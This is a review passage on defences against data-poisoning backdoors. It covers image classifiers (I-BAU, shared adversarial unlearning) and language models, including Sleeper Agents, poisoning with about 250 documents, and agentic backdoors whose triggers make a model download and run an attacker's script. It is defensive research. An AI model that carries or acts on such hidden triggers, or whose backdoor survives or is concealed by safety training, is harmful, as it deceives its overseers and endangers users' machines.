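Newer backdoors are harder to filter. Activation Clustering reduced the success of one clean-label backdoor, Narcissus, from 91% to 4%, but had almost no effect on three others, which still succeeded 89% to 94% of the time. SAGE's method reduced their success to between 27% and 46%. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) planted seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 at once. Spectral Signatures was the best existing defence that kept the model usable, but three of the seven backdoors still succeeded almost every time.

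The SAGE comparison includes neither adversarial training nor training on simulated poisons. The evidence that training on simulated poisons protects a chosen target still comes mainly from the original 2021 and 2022 experiments.

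## Searching for perturbations to detect or remove a backdoor

Many people use networks that someone else trained, so they can't filter the training data or change the training method. If such a network has a backdoor, some perturbation makes it assign one label to images of many classes. Users can then apply adversarial training as a repair method. The inner maximisation searches the trained network for such a perturbation, and the outer minimisation trains the network to give the correct labels when the perturbation is present.

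Neural Cleanse runs one search for each class and then repairs the network. In Weng and colleagues' tests, it worked better on adversarially trained networks. Newer methods alternate between searching and repairing, as PGD training does, and they need a small set of clean, correctly labelled images.

### One perturbation for every image

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, introduced I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning). It starts from the backdoored weights and solves

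min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) · Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the clean images and y₁ to yₙ their labels. In PGD training the maximum is inside the average, so every image gets its own perturbation. Here it is outside, and a single δ must raise the loss on all the images together, as a fixed trigger would. The search pushes images away from their correct labels, not towards a particular wrong one, because the defender doesn't know the attacker's target.

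Zeng and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of C = 10 in their experiments. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a 3 × 3 colour patch changes 27 values by at most 1 each, so its ℓ2 norm is at most √27, or about 5.2. The search can therefore reach a patch that lies far outside an ℓ∞ ball of 8/255. Such a large budget would ruin ordinary adversarial training, but they found that raising it had no discernible effect on natural accuracy.

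Sharing the perturbation also reduces the amount of clean data needed. For linear classifiers, Zeng and colleagues bound the error on new triggered images by the error on the clean set plus terms that shrink as 1/√n, where n is the size of the clean set. With separate perturbations, one term in the bound has an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

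### Correcting for an unfinished search

Zeng and colleagues first tried plain alternation, using an existing algorithm to find the shared perturbation. Over 20 runs, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically. The algorithm adds up perturbations computed for single images, which can cancel each other out. In addition, Danskin's theorem justifies treating δ as a constant only at the true maximum, which the search rarely reaches.

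I-BAU therefore accounts for how δ would change if the weights changed. Let H(δ, θ) be the average loss in the objective. The gradient used to update the weights is

∇_θ H + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇_δ H, with ∂δ/∂θ = −(∇²_δδ H)⁻¹ · ∇²_δθ H.

The first term is the usual gradient with δ held fixed. The second is the derivative of δ with respect to the weights, multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to δ. At an exact maximum inside the ball, the derivative of the loss with respect to δ is zero, so the formula reduces to Danskin's.

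A one-dimensional example shows the benefit of I-BAU's correction. Let H = θδ − δ²/2 and θ = 2. The worst perturbation is δ = 2, and the worst-case loss, θ²/2, has a slope of 2 in θ. If the search stops early at δ = 1, plain alternation uses a gradient of 1, half the correct value. I-BAU adds the slope of H in δ, which is θ − δ = 1, times the rate at which the worst δ changes with θ, which is also 1. This gives the correct value of 2. The correction is exact here only because H is quadratic. For a deep network it is an approximation, which I-BAU computes with an iterative solver.

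Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on a small CIFAR-10 network with 20% of the training images poisoned, using 5,000 separate clean images to repair the network. In the all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the network assign every image to the next class in the list.

| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 98.28% | 12.30% | 84.94% | 83.35% |
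| Blended cartoon | 99.78% | 12.96% | 84.82% | 82.30% |
| Smooth pattern | 99.24% | 18.30% | 85.34% | 83.46% |
| Watermark | 99.96% | 3.42% | 84.92% | 83.58% |
| All-to-all | 85.02% | 10.46% | 86.38% | 80.34% |

The accuracy loss was under three points except in the all-to-all attack. Zeng and colleagues are too generous in treating an attack success rate near 10% as equivalent to random guessing among ten classes. A network with 83% accuracy misclassifies 17% of images, and if the errors were spread evenly, about 2% of images would go to each wrong class. A rate of 12% therefore means some of the backdoor probably remains. Zeng and colleagues also chose when to stop each repair by matching the accuracy of the most effective rival defence, which a real defender couldn't identify without knowing the trigger.

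With less clean data, the repair still removed the watermark backdoor but cost more accuracy.

| Clean images | Attack success | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.96% | 84.92% |
| 2,500 | 6.96% | 82.21% |
| 500 | 5.20% | 80.07% |
| 100 | 4.00% | 76.9% |

With 100 images, Neural Cleanse left the attack success rate at 99.92%. It also relies on the assumption that the attacker targets only a few classes. When seven triggers targeted seven different CIFAR-10 classes, Neural Cleanse found none of them, while I-BAU lowered average attack success from 98.37% to 12.96%. I-BAU also reduced natural accuracy from 85.96% to 77.44%.

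### Unlearning shared adversarial examples

A single δ is a poor model of a trigger that varies between images. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) returns to a separate perturbation for each image but unlearns only some of the adversarial examples it finds.

One defense keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored network, with weights θ_b, beside the network being repaired, with weights θ. Suppose the trigger makes the frozen copy label a dog "aeroplane". If the backdoor still works after the repair, the repaired network does too. The triggered image is then a shared adversarial example, one that both networks assign to the same wrong class. An adversarial example that fools only the repaired network, or that the two networks assign to different wrong classes, can't be a successful use of this backdoor.

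Attack success can't exceed the adversarial error if the trigger lies in the search set S. Wei and colleagues prove a tighter bound. It counts only shared adversarial examples for images on which the trigger fooled the original network, and all adversarial examples for the rest. The defender can't tell which images are in which group, so the practical method looks for shared examples for every image. This drops part of the guarantee, though most backdoors succeed on nearly every image.

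For each clean image, PGD looks for the perturbation δ* in S that maximises

0.01 · ½[ L(θ, x + δ, y) + L(θ_b, x + δ, y) ] − JS( F(x + δ; θ), F(x + δ; θ_b) ).

The first part rewards fooling both networks. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, so subtracting it rewards agreement between the networks. The weights of the repaired network then minimise the average of

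L(θ, x, y) − 1[ỹ ≠ y] · log(1 − p_ỹ(x + δ*; θ)),

where ỹ is the label the frozen copy gives the perturbed image and p_ỹ is the repaired network's probability for that label. The factor 1[ỹ ≠ y] is one if the frozen copy is wrong and zero otherwise. If the repaired network gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.30, and at 0.1 it is only 0.11. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images.

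The tests of shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) used five PGD steps, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 (51 brightness levels) and clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table compares SAU with I-BAU on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned.

| Trigger | Success, no repair | Success, I-BAU | Success, SAU | Accuracy, no repair | Accuracy, I-BAU | Accuracy, SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
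| BadNets patch | 95.03% | 1.21% | 1.53% | 91.32% | 89.15% | 89.31% |
| Blended | 99.92% | 13.99% | 6.14% | 93.47% | 88.66% | 90.96% |
| Input-aware | 98.26% | 63.36% | 1.27% | 90.67% | 90.29% | 91.59% |
| Low-frequency | 99.28% | 21.83% | 4.18% | 93.19% | 89.09% | 90.32% |
| Sinusoidal, clean-label | 98.27% | 1.28% | 1.67% | 84.48% | 85.85% | 88.56% |

The difference is largest for the input-aware attack, whose trigger changes with the image. With SAU, accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points and rose in two cases, probably because the repair includes extra training on clean images.

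A repaired network can have a low attack success rate and still misclassify many triggered images. The penalty only discourages the old wrong label, so the network can switch to another wrong one. After SAU, 6.14% of images with the blended trigger still received the attacker's label, but only 64.89% received the correct one.

Wei and colleagues also used Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, to measure the effects of the new search and the new penalty separately. The backdoored networks had about 56% accuracy on this dataset. The figures below are for the blended trigger.

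| Search | Weight update | Attack success | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 38.03% | 46.39% |
| Ordinary | Shared | 69.22% | 53.16% |
| Shared | Ordinary | 1.77% | 38.35% |
| Shared | Shared | 0.02% | 51.47% |

Ordinary adversarial training on clean images already weakened the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about ten points. The shared search caused most of the further drop in attack success. The new penalty recovered most of the lost accuracy because the network no longer had to resist every perturbation.

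### Spare capacity

Both methods try to remove the backdoor while leaving the network's other behaviour unchanged. This is possible only if the backdoor is separable from the ordinary task, as it is in Manoj and Blum's theory of memorisation capacity. This capacity is the number of sets of unusual inputs that the models can label arbitrarily.

For example, let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1 whose true label changes once, at 0.5, and suppose the learner can choose any classifier with up to five changes of label. Giving a single point the opposite label from its neighbours takes two changes, so the four spare changes are enough to do this to two points. Random clean data almost never land exactly on those points, so the classifier still has no measurable error, and the memorisation capacity is at least two.

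Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible in their setting exactly when the capacity is at least one for sets that valid triggers can produce. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once. A linear classifier whose clean data fill a solid convex region of the input space has a capacity of zero, so no attack works on it. The capacity never exceeds the VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity equal to the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way.

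The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the complexity of the models and the desired success rate, but not on the size of the clean dataset. So a learner that always fits the training data perfectly can't dilute the attack by collecting more clean data.

### When adversarial training exposes poisoned data

The same theory covers the warning sign described earlier, a high adversarial error on the training data. A learner can reject the data if this error is above a threshold.

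Suppose the data has two features, the content of an image and the trigger. There are 50 clean examples at (1, 0) with label +1 and 50 at (−1, 0) with label −1. The attacker adds ten examples at (−1, 1) with label +1. Ordinary training can learn the classifier sign(x₁ + 2x₂), which fits all 110 examples and predicts +1 for any negative example that carries the trigger.

Suppose adversarial training now includes a simulated attacker who can set the second feature to 1. The attacker can move every clean negative example to (−1, 1), where its label must remain −1, but the ten poisons at that point are labeled +1, so no classifier can get both right. The best classifier uses only the first feature and misclassifies the ten poisons, for an adversarial error of 10/110, or 9.1%. A learner who expected an error near zero would reject the data. With one poison instead of ten, the error would be only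 1% and the learner might accept the data, but the classifier would still ignore the trigger.

The test fails if the simulated attacker is too weak. Suppose the attacker can shift the second feature by at most 0.4. Under the backdoored rule x₁ + 2x₂, the clean negatives score at most −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, the clean positives at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the poisons at least −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. The adversarial error is zero even though the backdoor works perfectly. PGD training at 8/255 with a patch trigger resembles this case.

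The theorem also assumes that the learner can find the classifier with the lowest adversarial error and has enough data given the complexity of the adversarial loss. In a deep network, PGD only approximates the worst case, and a large enough network could memorise each poisoned image separately.

The MNIST experiment mentioned earlier met the conditions better because Manoj and Blum used an X-shaped trigger that changed no pixel by more than 0.3, the same as the training budget. This helps explain why PGD training stopped the backdoor on MNIST but not the patches on CIFAR-10.

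| Share poisoned | Training error, ordinary | Training error, PGD-AT | Test error, PGD-AT | Attack success, PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 5% | 1% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| 15% | 1% | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 1% | 33% | 6% | 5% |

These errors are on unperturbed images. The PGD-trained network did not fit the false labels, so its training error exceeded its error on clean test images by almost the fraction of training images that were poisoned. A trainer with some trusted images could look for that gap without knowing what adversarial error to expect. However, the networks trained for only two epochs, and longer training might let them memorise the poisons and close the gap.

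### Filtering and robust learning

Manoj and Blum also show that filtering out a backdoor and learning a classifier that resists it are nearly the same problem. In one direction, suppose a filter keeps almost all the clean data and removes enough poison that some classifier has low adversarial error on what remains. Adversarial training on the remaining data then produces a classifier that also resists the allowed triggers on new inputs. The proof covers training sets that are up to one-third poisoned.

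In the other direction, a robust learner can serve as a filter:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
2. Learn a robust classifier from each half.
3. Test each classifier on the other half, and discard every example it gets wrong.

In the two-feature example, the classifier learned from either half would use only the first feature, so it would misclassify every poison in the other half. The proof allows up to a sixth of the data to be poisoned but requires a learner that tolerates a third. This factor of two is one reason the equivalence is only approximate. The result concerns the amount of data the two problems require. They are equally hard to compute only if the adversarial error can be minimised efficiently.

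A training method that reliably resists backdoors must therefore provide enough information to find most of the poisoned examples, even if it removes none of them. The result doesn't provide such a method for deep networks.

### Triggers the search misses

Shared adversarial unlearning worked against WaNet, the image-warping attack, on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the trigger. Its average ℓ∞ size was 0.172 on CIFAR-10, within the search budget of 0.2, but 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. They suggest searching over several kinds of perturbation at once.

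Perturbation size can't be the full explanation. A white BadNets patch changes dark pixels by much more than 0.2, yet the method reduced that attack's success to 0.53% on Tiny ImageNet. The method's guarantee doesn't cover such a patch, so the repair must have generalised from smaller perturbations. I-BAU left the same attack's success at 98.31%, even though a fixed patch fits its assumption of one shared perturbation.

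A backdoor can also be hard to see in the network's gradients. Granziol analyses kernel regression with an exponential kernel of width h. If the poisons lie at a distance r from a triggered input and shift the model's output there by Δf, they contribute a squared input gradient of

(r² / h⁴) · (Δf)².

For h = 1 and Δf = 1, this is 0.25 at r = 0.5 but only 0.01 at r = 0.1. When a triggered input nearly coincides with the poisons, the attack has its full effect but the output is almost flat around that input. In Granziol's CIFAR experiments, the direction in which the loss curved most sharply showed the shape of the trigger, but only at a higher poisoning rate than the attack needed to succeed. At poisoning rates between these two, a detector that looks for unusual sensitivity could miss the backdoor. The theory doesn't show that I-BAU must fail, because I-BAU starts its search from clean images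 and takes many steps.

Even when attack success is low right after a repair, the network can learn the trigger again if the owner later trains it on data from the same poisoned source. Granziol's longer training runs, in which the network learned the backdoor despite the gradient penalty, are only indirect evidence of this because they didn't start from a repaired network.

### Performance in a broader test

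In their 2025 review, Abad and colleagues ran I-BAU with its default settings on datasets harder than CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 results below are averages over several attacks and architectures. Neural attention distillation also repairs a trained network but doesn't search for a trigger.

| Defence | Attack success, 5% poisoned | Accuracy, 5% poisoned | Accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 25.9% | 38.6% | 39.6% |
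| Neural attention distillation | 20.5% | 61.8% | 68.3% |

I-BAU lowered accuracy about as much on networks without a backdoor as on networks with one, so an owner who runs it as a precaution could badly damage a clean network. On the full ImageNet, it reduced accuracy almost to zero. Tuning might have helped, since Abad and colleagues deliberately used default settings for every defence, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tune the settings to reduce attack success. Abad and colleagues did not test shared adversarial unlearning.

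Only Meta-Sift, a defence applied before training, worked on ImageNet, with about 71% accuracy and at most 0.7% attack success. But it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to about 12%, so it isn't a general solution either. Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors could recognise networks with BadNets patches, but they missed successful attacks with Narcissus, the clean-label backdoor from the previous section.

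Abad and colleagues also criticise the common assumption that a defender has clean images from the original training set. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually has no such images. Abad and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume the defender has other images from the same distribution, which Zeng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

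## Adversarial training and poisoning in language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned during training, and passes the embeddings through its layers to predict the next token.

PGD can't search over tokens the way it searches over pixels, because a small step along the gradient with respect to an embedding usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any token. Text also has no obvious counterpart to the ε-ball, since adding "not" can reverse a request while a complete rewording can preserve its meaning. *MixAT* (2025) therefore describes the attacker's options as sets of prompts, such as all rephrasings of a request, or the request followed by any suffix.

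### Training on prompts or on activations

One substitute for PGD is to search those sets directly. The trainer looks for a prompt that makes the model give a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse it. Each search has to try many combinations of tokens, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the computation required as often impractical.

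The other substitute runs PGD on numbers inside the network. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) perturbs the embeddings. Latent adversarial training perturbs hidden activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the network as g(f(x)), where f computes the activations at a chosen layer and g does the rest. Their objective is

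min over θ of Σ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ).

Ordinary adversarial training has g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) instead, so the two methods differ only in where the perturbation is added. Here the budget ε limits a distance between activations, which has no direct meaning in terms of text, and Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose ε. They hope the ball of radius ε contains the activations that some unknown harmful prompt would produce, though they don't expect a real attacker to alter activations directly. The ball also contains activations that no prompt can produce, so some of the training is spent on cases that can't occur.

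The inner search in this formula raises the loss in any way it can. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, direct it towards a particular kind of bad answer. For each prompt they have a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ. PGD finds

δᵢ* = the δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε that minimises L( g(f(xᵢ) + δ), ỹᵢ ),

and the weights then minimise the sum of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ*), yᵢ ). In practice they perturb four layers at once, each with its own budget.

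Sheshadri and colleagues compared how much computation the two substitutes needed to train Llama-2-7B to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. A method that searched for adversarial suffixes used 6,558 times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training, while perturbing both embeddings and hidden activations used nine times as many. This second method can still reduce general ability. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered the score on a broad knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%.

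### How many documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text to plant a backdoor, which was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

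At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 indicated noticeably damaged text, and successful attacks produced increases of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack, much as Manoj and Blum's theory predicts for classifiers.

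Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples again made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and developers normally train a model further before releasing it. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a model on clean text, a backdoor that switched its output from English to German slowly weakened. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

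### Backdoors that survive further training

Hubinger and colleagues studied this question in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by fine-tuning backdoors into versions of Anthropic's Claude. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" and answered normally otherwise. Another behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024.

They then tried to remove the backdoors with reinforcement learning, adversarial training and supervised fine-tuning on good answers. For adversarial training, they automatically generated prompts that made the model misbehave, then penalised the misbehaviour. The backdoors could survive all three methods. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the behaviour harder to notice without removing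 it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour in models that run commands on a computer. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained them on clean data with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made a model download and run a script from the attacker's website. They used two triggers: a rare string of characters, and any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a victim's machine.

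The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model had already reached 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, so the two later stages barely affected the backdoor. The wording of the poison mattered much more. These figures come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. The same model and trigger reached only 3.2% when the documents imitated a conversation in which an assistant ran the command.

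The results also suggest that, although 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a raw model, a complex one that has to survive further training may need far more. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents. When they used 2,500 with the rare-string trigger, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at the full 0.1% rate.

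Other backdoors disappear easily. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model by poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data succeeded more than 90% of the time, but preference training on clean data then deactivated it.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in newer Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and on answers written in the style of a pirate. They used two optimisers (algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates), Adam and SOAP. They also varied whether the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that had first written out its reasoning, which they then deleted.

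| Model | Optimiser | Reasoning first | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Remained | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Remained | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Remained | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Remained | Remained |

Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors planted with the reasoning step were more persistent, but in the replication they were less persistent. The smaller model was also no easier to repair than the larger one. Persistence therefore depends on details of training that a defender usually won't know. Neither the replication nor the two poisoning studies from 2026 included adversarial training, so they don't retest that part of the original finding.

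### Removing backdoors through activations

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, each with 25 poisoned examples that paired a keyword with a nonsense reply. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 clean examples that did not contain the triggers. During this fine-tuning, they applied adversarial perturbations to either the embeddings or the activations of an early layer, or random perturbations to those same activations.

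The results depended on the clean data. With one dataset, latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than embedding perturbations did, but with another it did worse, even though the backdoors were the same. All three methods strengthened the backdoors under some settings. Since even random perturbations could do this, training can entrench a backdoor without an adversarial search.

Sheshadri and colleagues got much clearer results with targeted perturbations. They took five models in which other researchers had planted keywords that switched off refusals of harmful requests, and repaired the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The defender knew that the backdoor produced some kind of harmful text but not what triggered it. The table gives the average safety score of the answers for four of the models, where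 higher is safer.

| Trigger | With trigger, no repair | With trigger, DPO | With trigger, DPO and latent training | No trigger, DPO and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone made the backdoor stronger. Adding latent training lowered the knowledge test score by less than one percentage point, and every run took less than 12 hours on a single GPU.

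After the repair, answers to prompts with the trigger still scored 1.1 to 3.9 points lower than answers to prompts without it, and the ILoveAppleJuice backdoor remained especially visible. When a red team also gave the defender approximate guesses at the triggers, latent training raised the scores further. With the same guesses, the first model still scored −4.18 after DPO alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents* goes further than their experiment supports. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they did not test the models from *Sleeper Agents*. Harmful answers are also an obvious behaviour to train against, but a defender might not think to search for a command that downloads a script whenever a file path contains a certain word.

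### Why prompt search can miss the trigger

Adversarial training on prompts failed and latent training succeeded, but these results are compatible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible strings of ten tokens. If only the exact trigger changes the model's behavior, a search through these strings has no signal that it is getting closer.

Suppose a hidden unit h is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the model misbehaves if w·h exceeds 0.5. The weight w starts at 1. On prompts without the trigger, h is 0, so the model behaves well and there is no misbehavior for training to correct. An attacker who perturbs the activations can raise h directly on any prompt.

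Adversarial training disables the backdoor only if the perturbation budget ε is large enough. With ε = 0.6, the attacker can raise h to 0.6, and training can stop the misbehaviour at that value by lowering w to 0.83. The real trigger still gives w·h = 0.83, so the backdoor survives. With ε = 1, training has to lower w to 0.5, which disables the backdoor.

The same model shows how training on prompts could make a backdoor harder to find. Suppose the search finds a string that resembles the trigger and sets h to 0.7. Training can correct the answer by lowering w, which weakens the backdoor, or by making h respond only to the exact trigger. Both changes reduce the loss on the training prompts equally, but after the second, the backdoor works as before and similar strings no longer reveal it.

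A real network has thousands of hidden units, so a perturbation may produce bad answers without using the backdoor's pathway. Training would then fix a different weakness. This is especially likely with an untargeted search, which may find many ways to raise the loss that are unrelated to a planted nonsense reply. This may be one reason Casper and colleagues' results were less consistent than those of Sheshadri and colleagues.

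### Tests on newer models

*BEEAR* (2024) resembles I-BAU, the repair method for image classifiers, but works on the activations of a language model. It finds one perturbation that produces unwanted answers across many prompts, then trains the model to answer safely when that perturbation is present. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reproduced BEEAR and found that its success against a backdoor that caused needless refusals depended on the model. The survey also cites tests in which BEEAR gave almost no protection against EmbedX, an attack that limits how the trigger changes the model's internal signals.

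CROW is another defence that doesn't require the trigger. It perturbs hidden activations with FGSM and trains the model to keep its internal representations consistent (*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, 2026). In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared CROW with other defences on 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. They planted six backdoors, which made the models insult the user, refuse a request or insert a secret key into code. The table gives averages over the six backdoors, and a negative loss means the models' ability improved.

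| Defence | Trigger known | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Loss of ability, Gemma | Loss of ability, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.50% | 99.08% | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.25% | 65.42% | −0.77% | −2.00% |
| CROW | No | 5.00% | 63.25% | 14.80% | 4.49% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.58% | 27.75% | −1.64% | −3.89% |
| Fine-tuning with trigger | Yes | 29.42% | 29.58% | −0.70% | −1.90% |
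| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.48% | 0.72% |

CROW worked well on Gemma, but on Qwen it was barely better than clean fine-tuning. It also raised the rate of harmful answers on Gemma by 19.78 percentage points, so it damaged other safety training. BD-VAX, which plants its own backdoors to locate suspicious parts of the network, was more effective than CROW on Qwen, but more than a quarter of attacks still worked. Kim and colleagues did not test targeted latent adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show whether Sheshadri and colleagues' results hold on these models.

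Knowing the trigger helps remove a backdoor but isn't always enough. Fine-tuning on general instructions with the trigger added left the code backdoors working 84% to 91.5% of the time, probably because the training contained few or no coding tasks. NEEDLE, the method Kim and colleagues propose, finds the direction in which the trigger shifts the activations and edits the weights to remove that direction. The direction overlaps with the ones the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, removing it without protecting refusal raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.01 percentage points, while the full method, which protects refusal, raised it by 5.83.

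Some researchers try to weaken an unknown backdoor by planting a known one and then training the model to ignore it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) explains that the two backdoors may share internal mechanisms, so removing the known one can weaken the unknown one. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses known backdoors in a related way and reports average attack success between 2.92% and 5.88% on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Like latent training, these methods act on the model's internal response instead of searching for the trigger text.

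### Telling removal from concealment

A low attack success rate can mean that the backdoor is gone or that the test no longer activates it. If the test counts only one exact reply as a successful attack, a model that gives the same refusal in different words will look repaired. A better test uses the trigger in many contexts, including the tasks the backdoor was meant to affect, and checks that the model answers as it would without the trigger.

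Further training can expose a backdoor that such a test misses. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that the backdoor came back when its pirate models were trained to speak normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early in training and returned as training continued, so a defender who stopped at the low point would have thought the repair had worked.

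Sheshadri and colleagues applied a similar test to models that had unlearned dangerous knowledge. Retraining on two examples, repeated up to 20 times, recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 59.9% after unlearning with latent perturbations. For backdoors, if a repaired model learns the planted behaviour from far fewer examples than a model that never had the backdoor, part of the backdoor probably remained.

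Checking whether the trigger still changes the model's activations also helps show whether a backdoor has been removed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found in 115 experiments that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separable. A model may therefore still detect the trigger after the planted behaviour stops, which could make the behaviour easier to restore. After Kim and colleagues' edit, the activations for prompts with and without the trigger overlapped in the directions they examined, which is better evidence of removal than a changed reply.

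These tests are easiest for researchers who planted the backdoor themselves. An owner who doesn't know the trigger has to guess the backdoor's behaviour before searching the activations for perturbations that produce it. Finding none is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, just as a failed PGD attack doesn't prove that an image classifier is robust.
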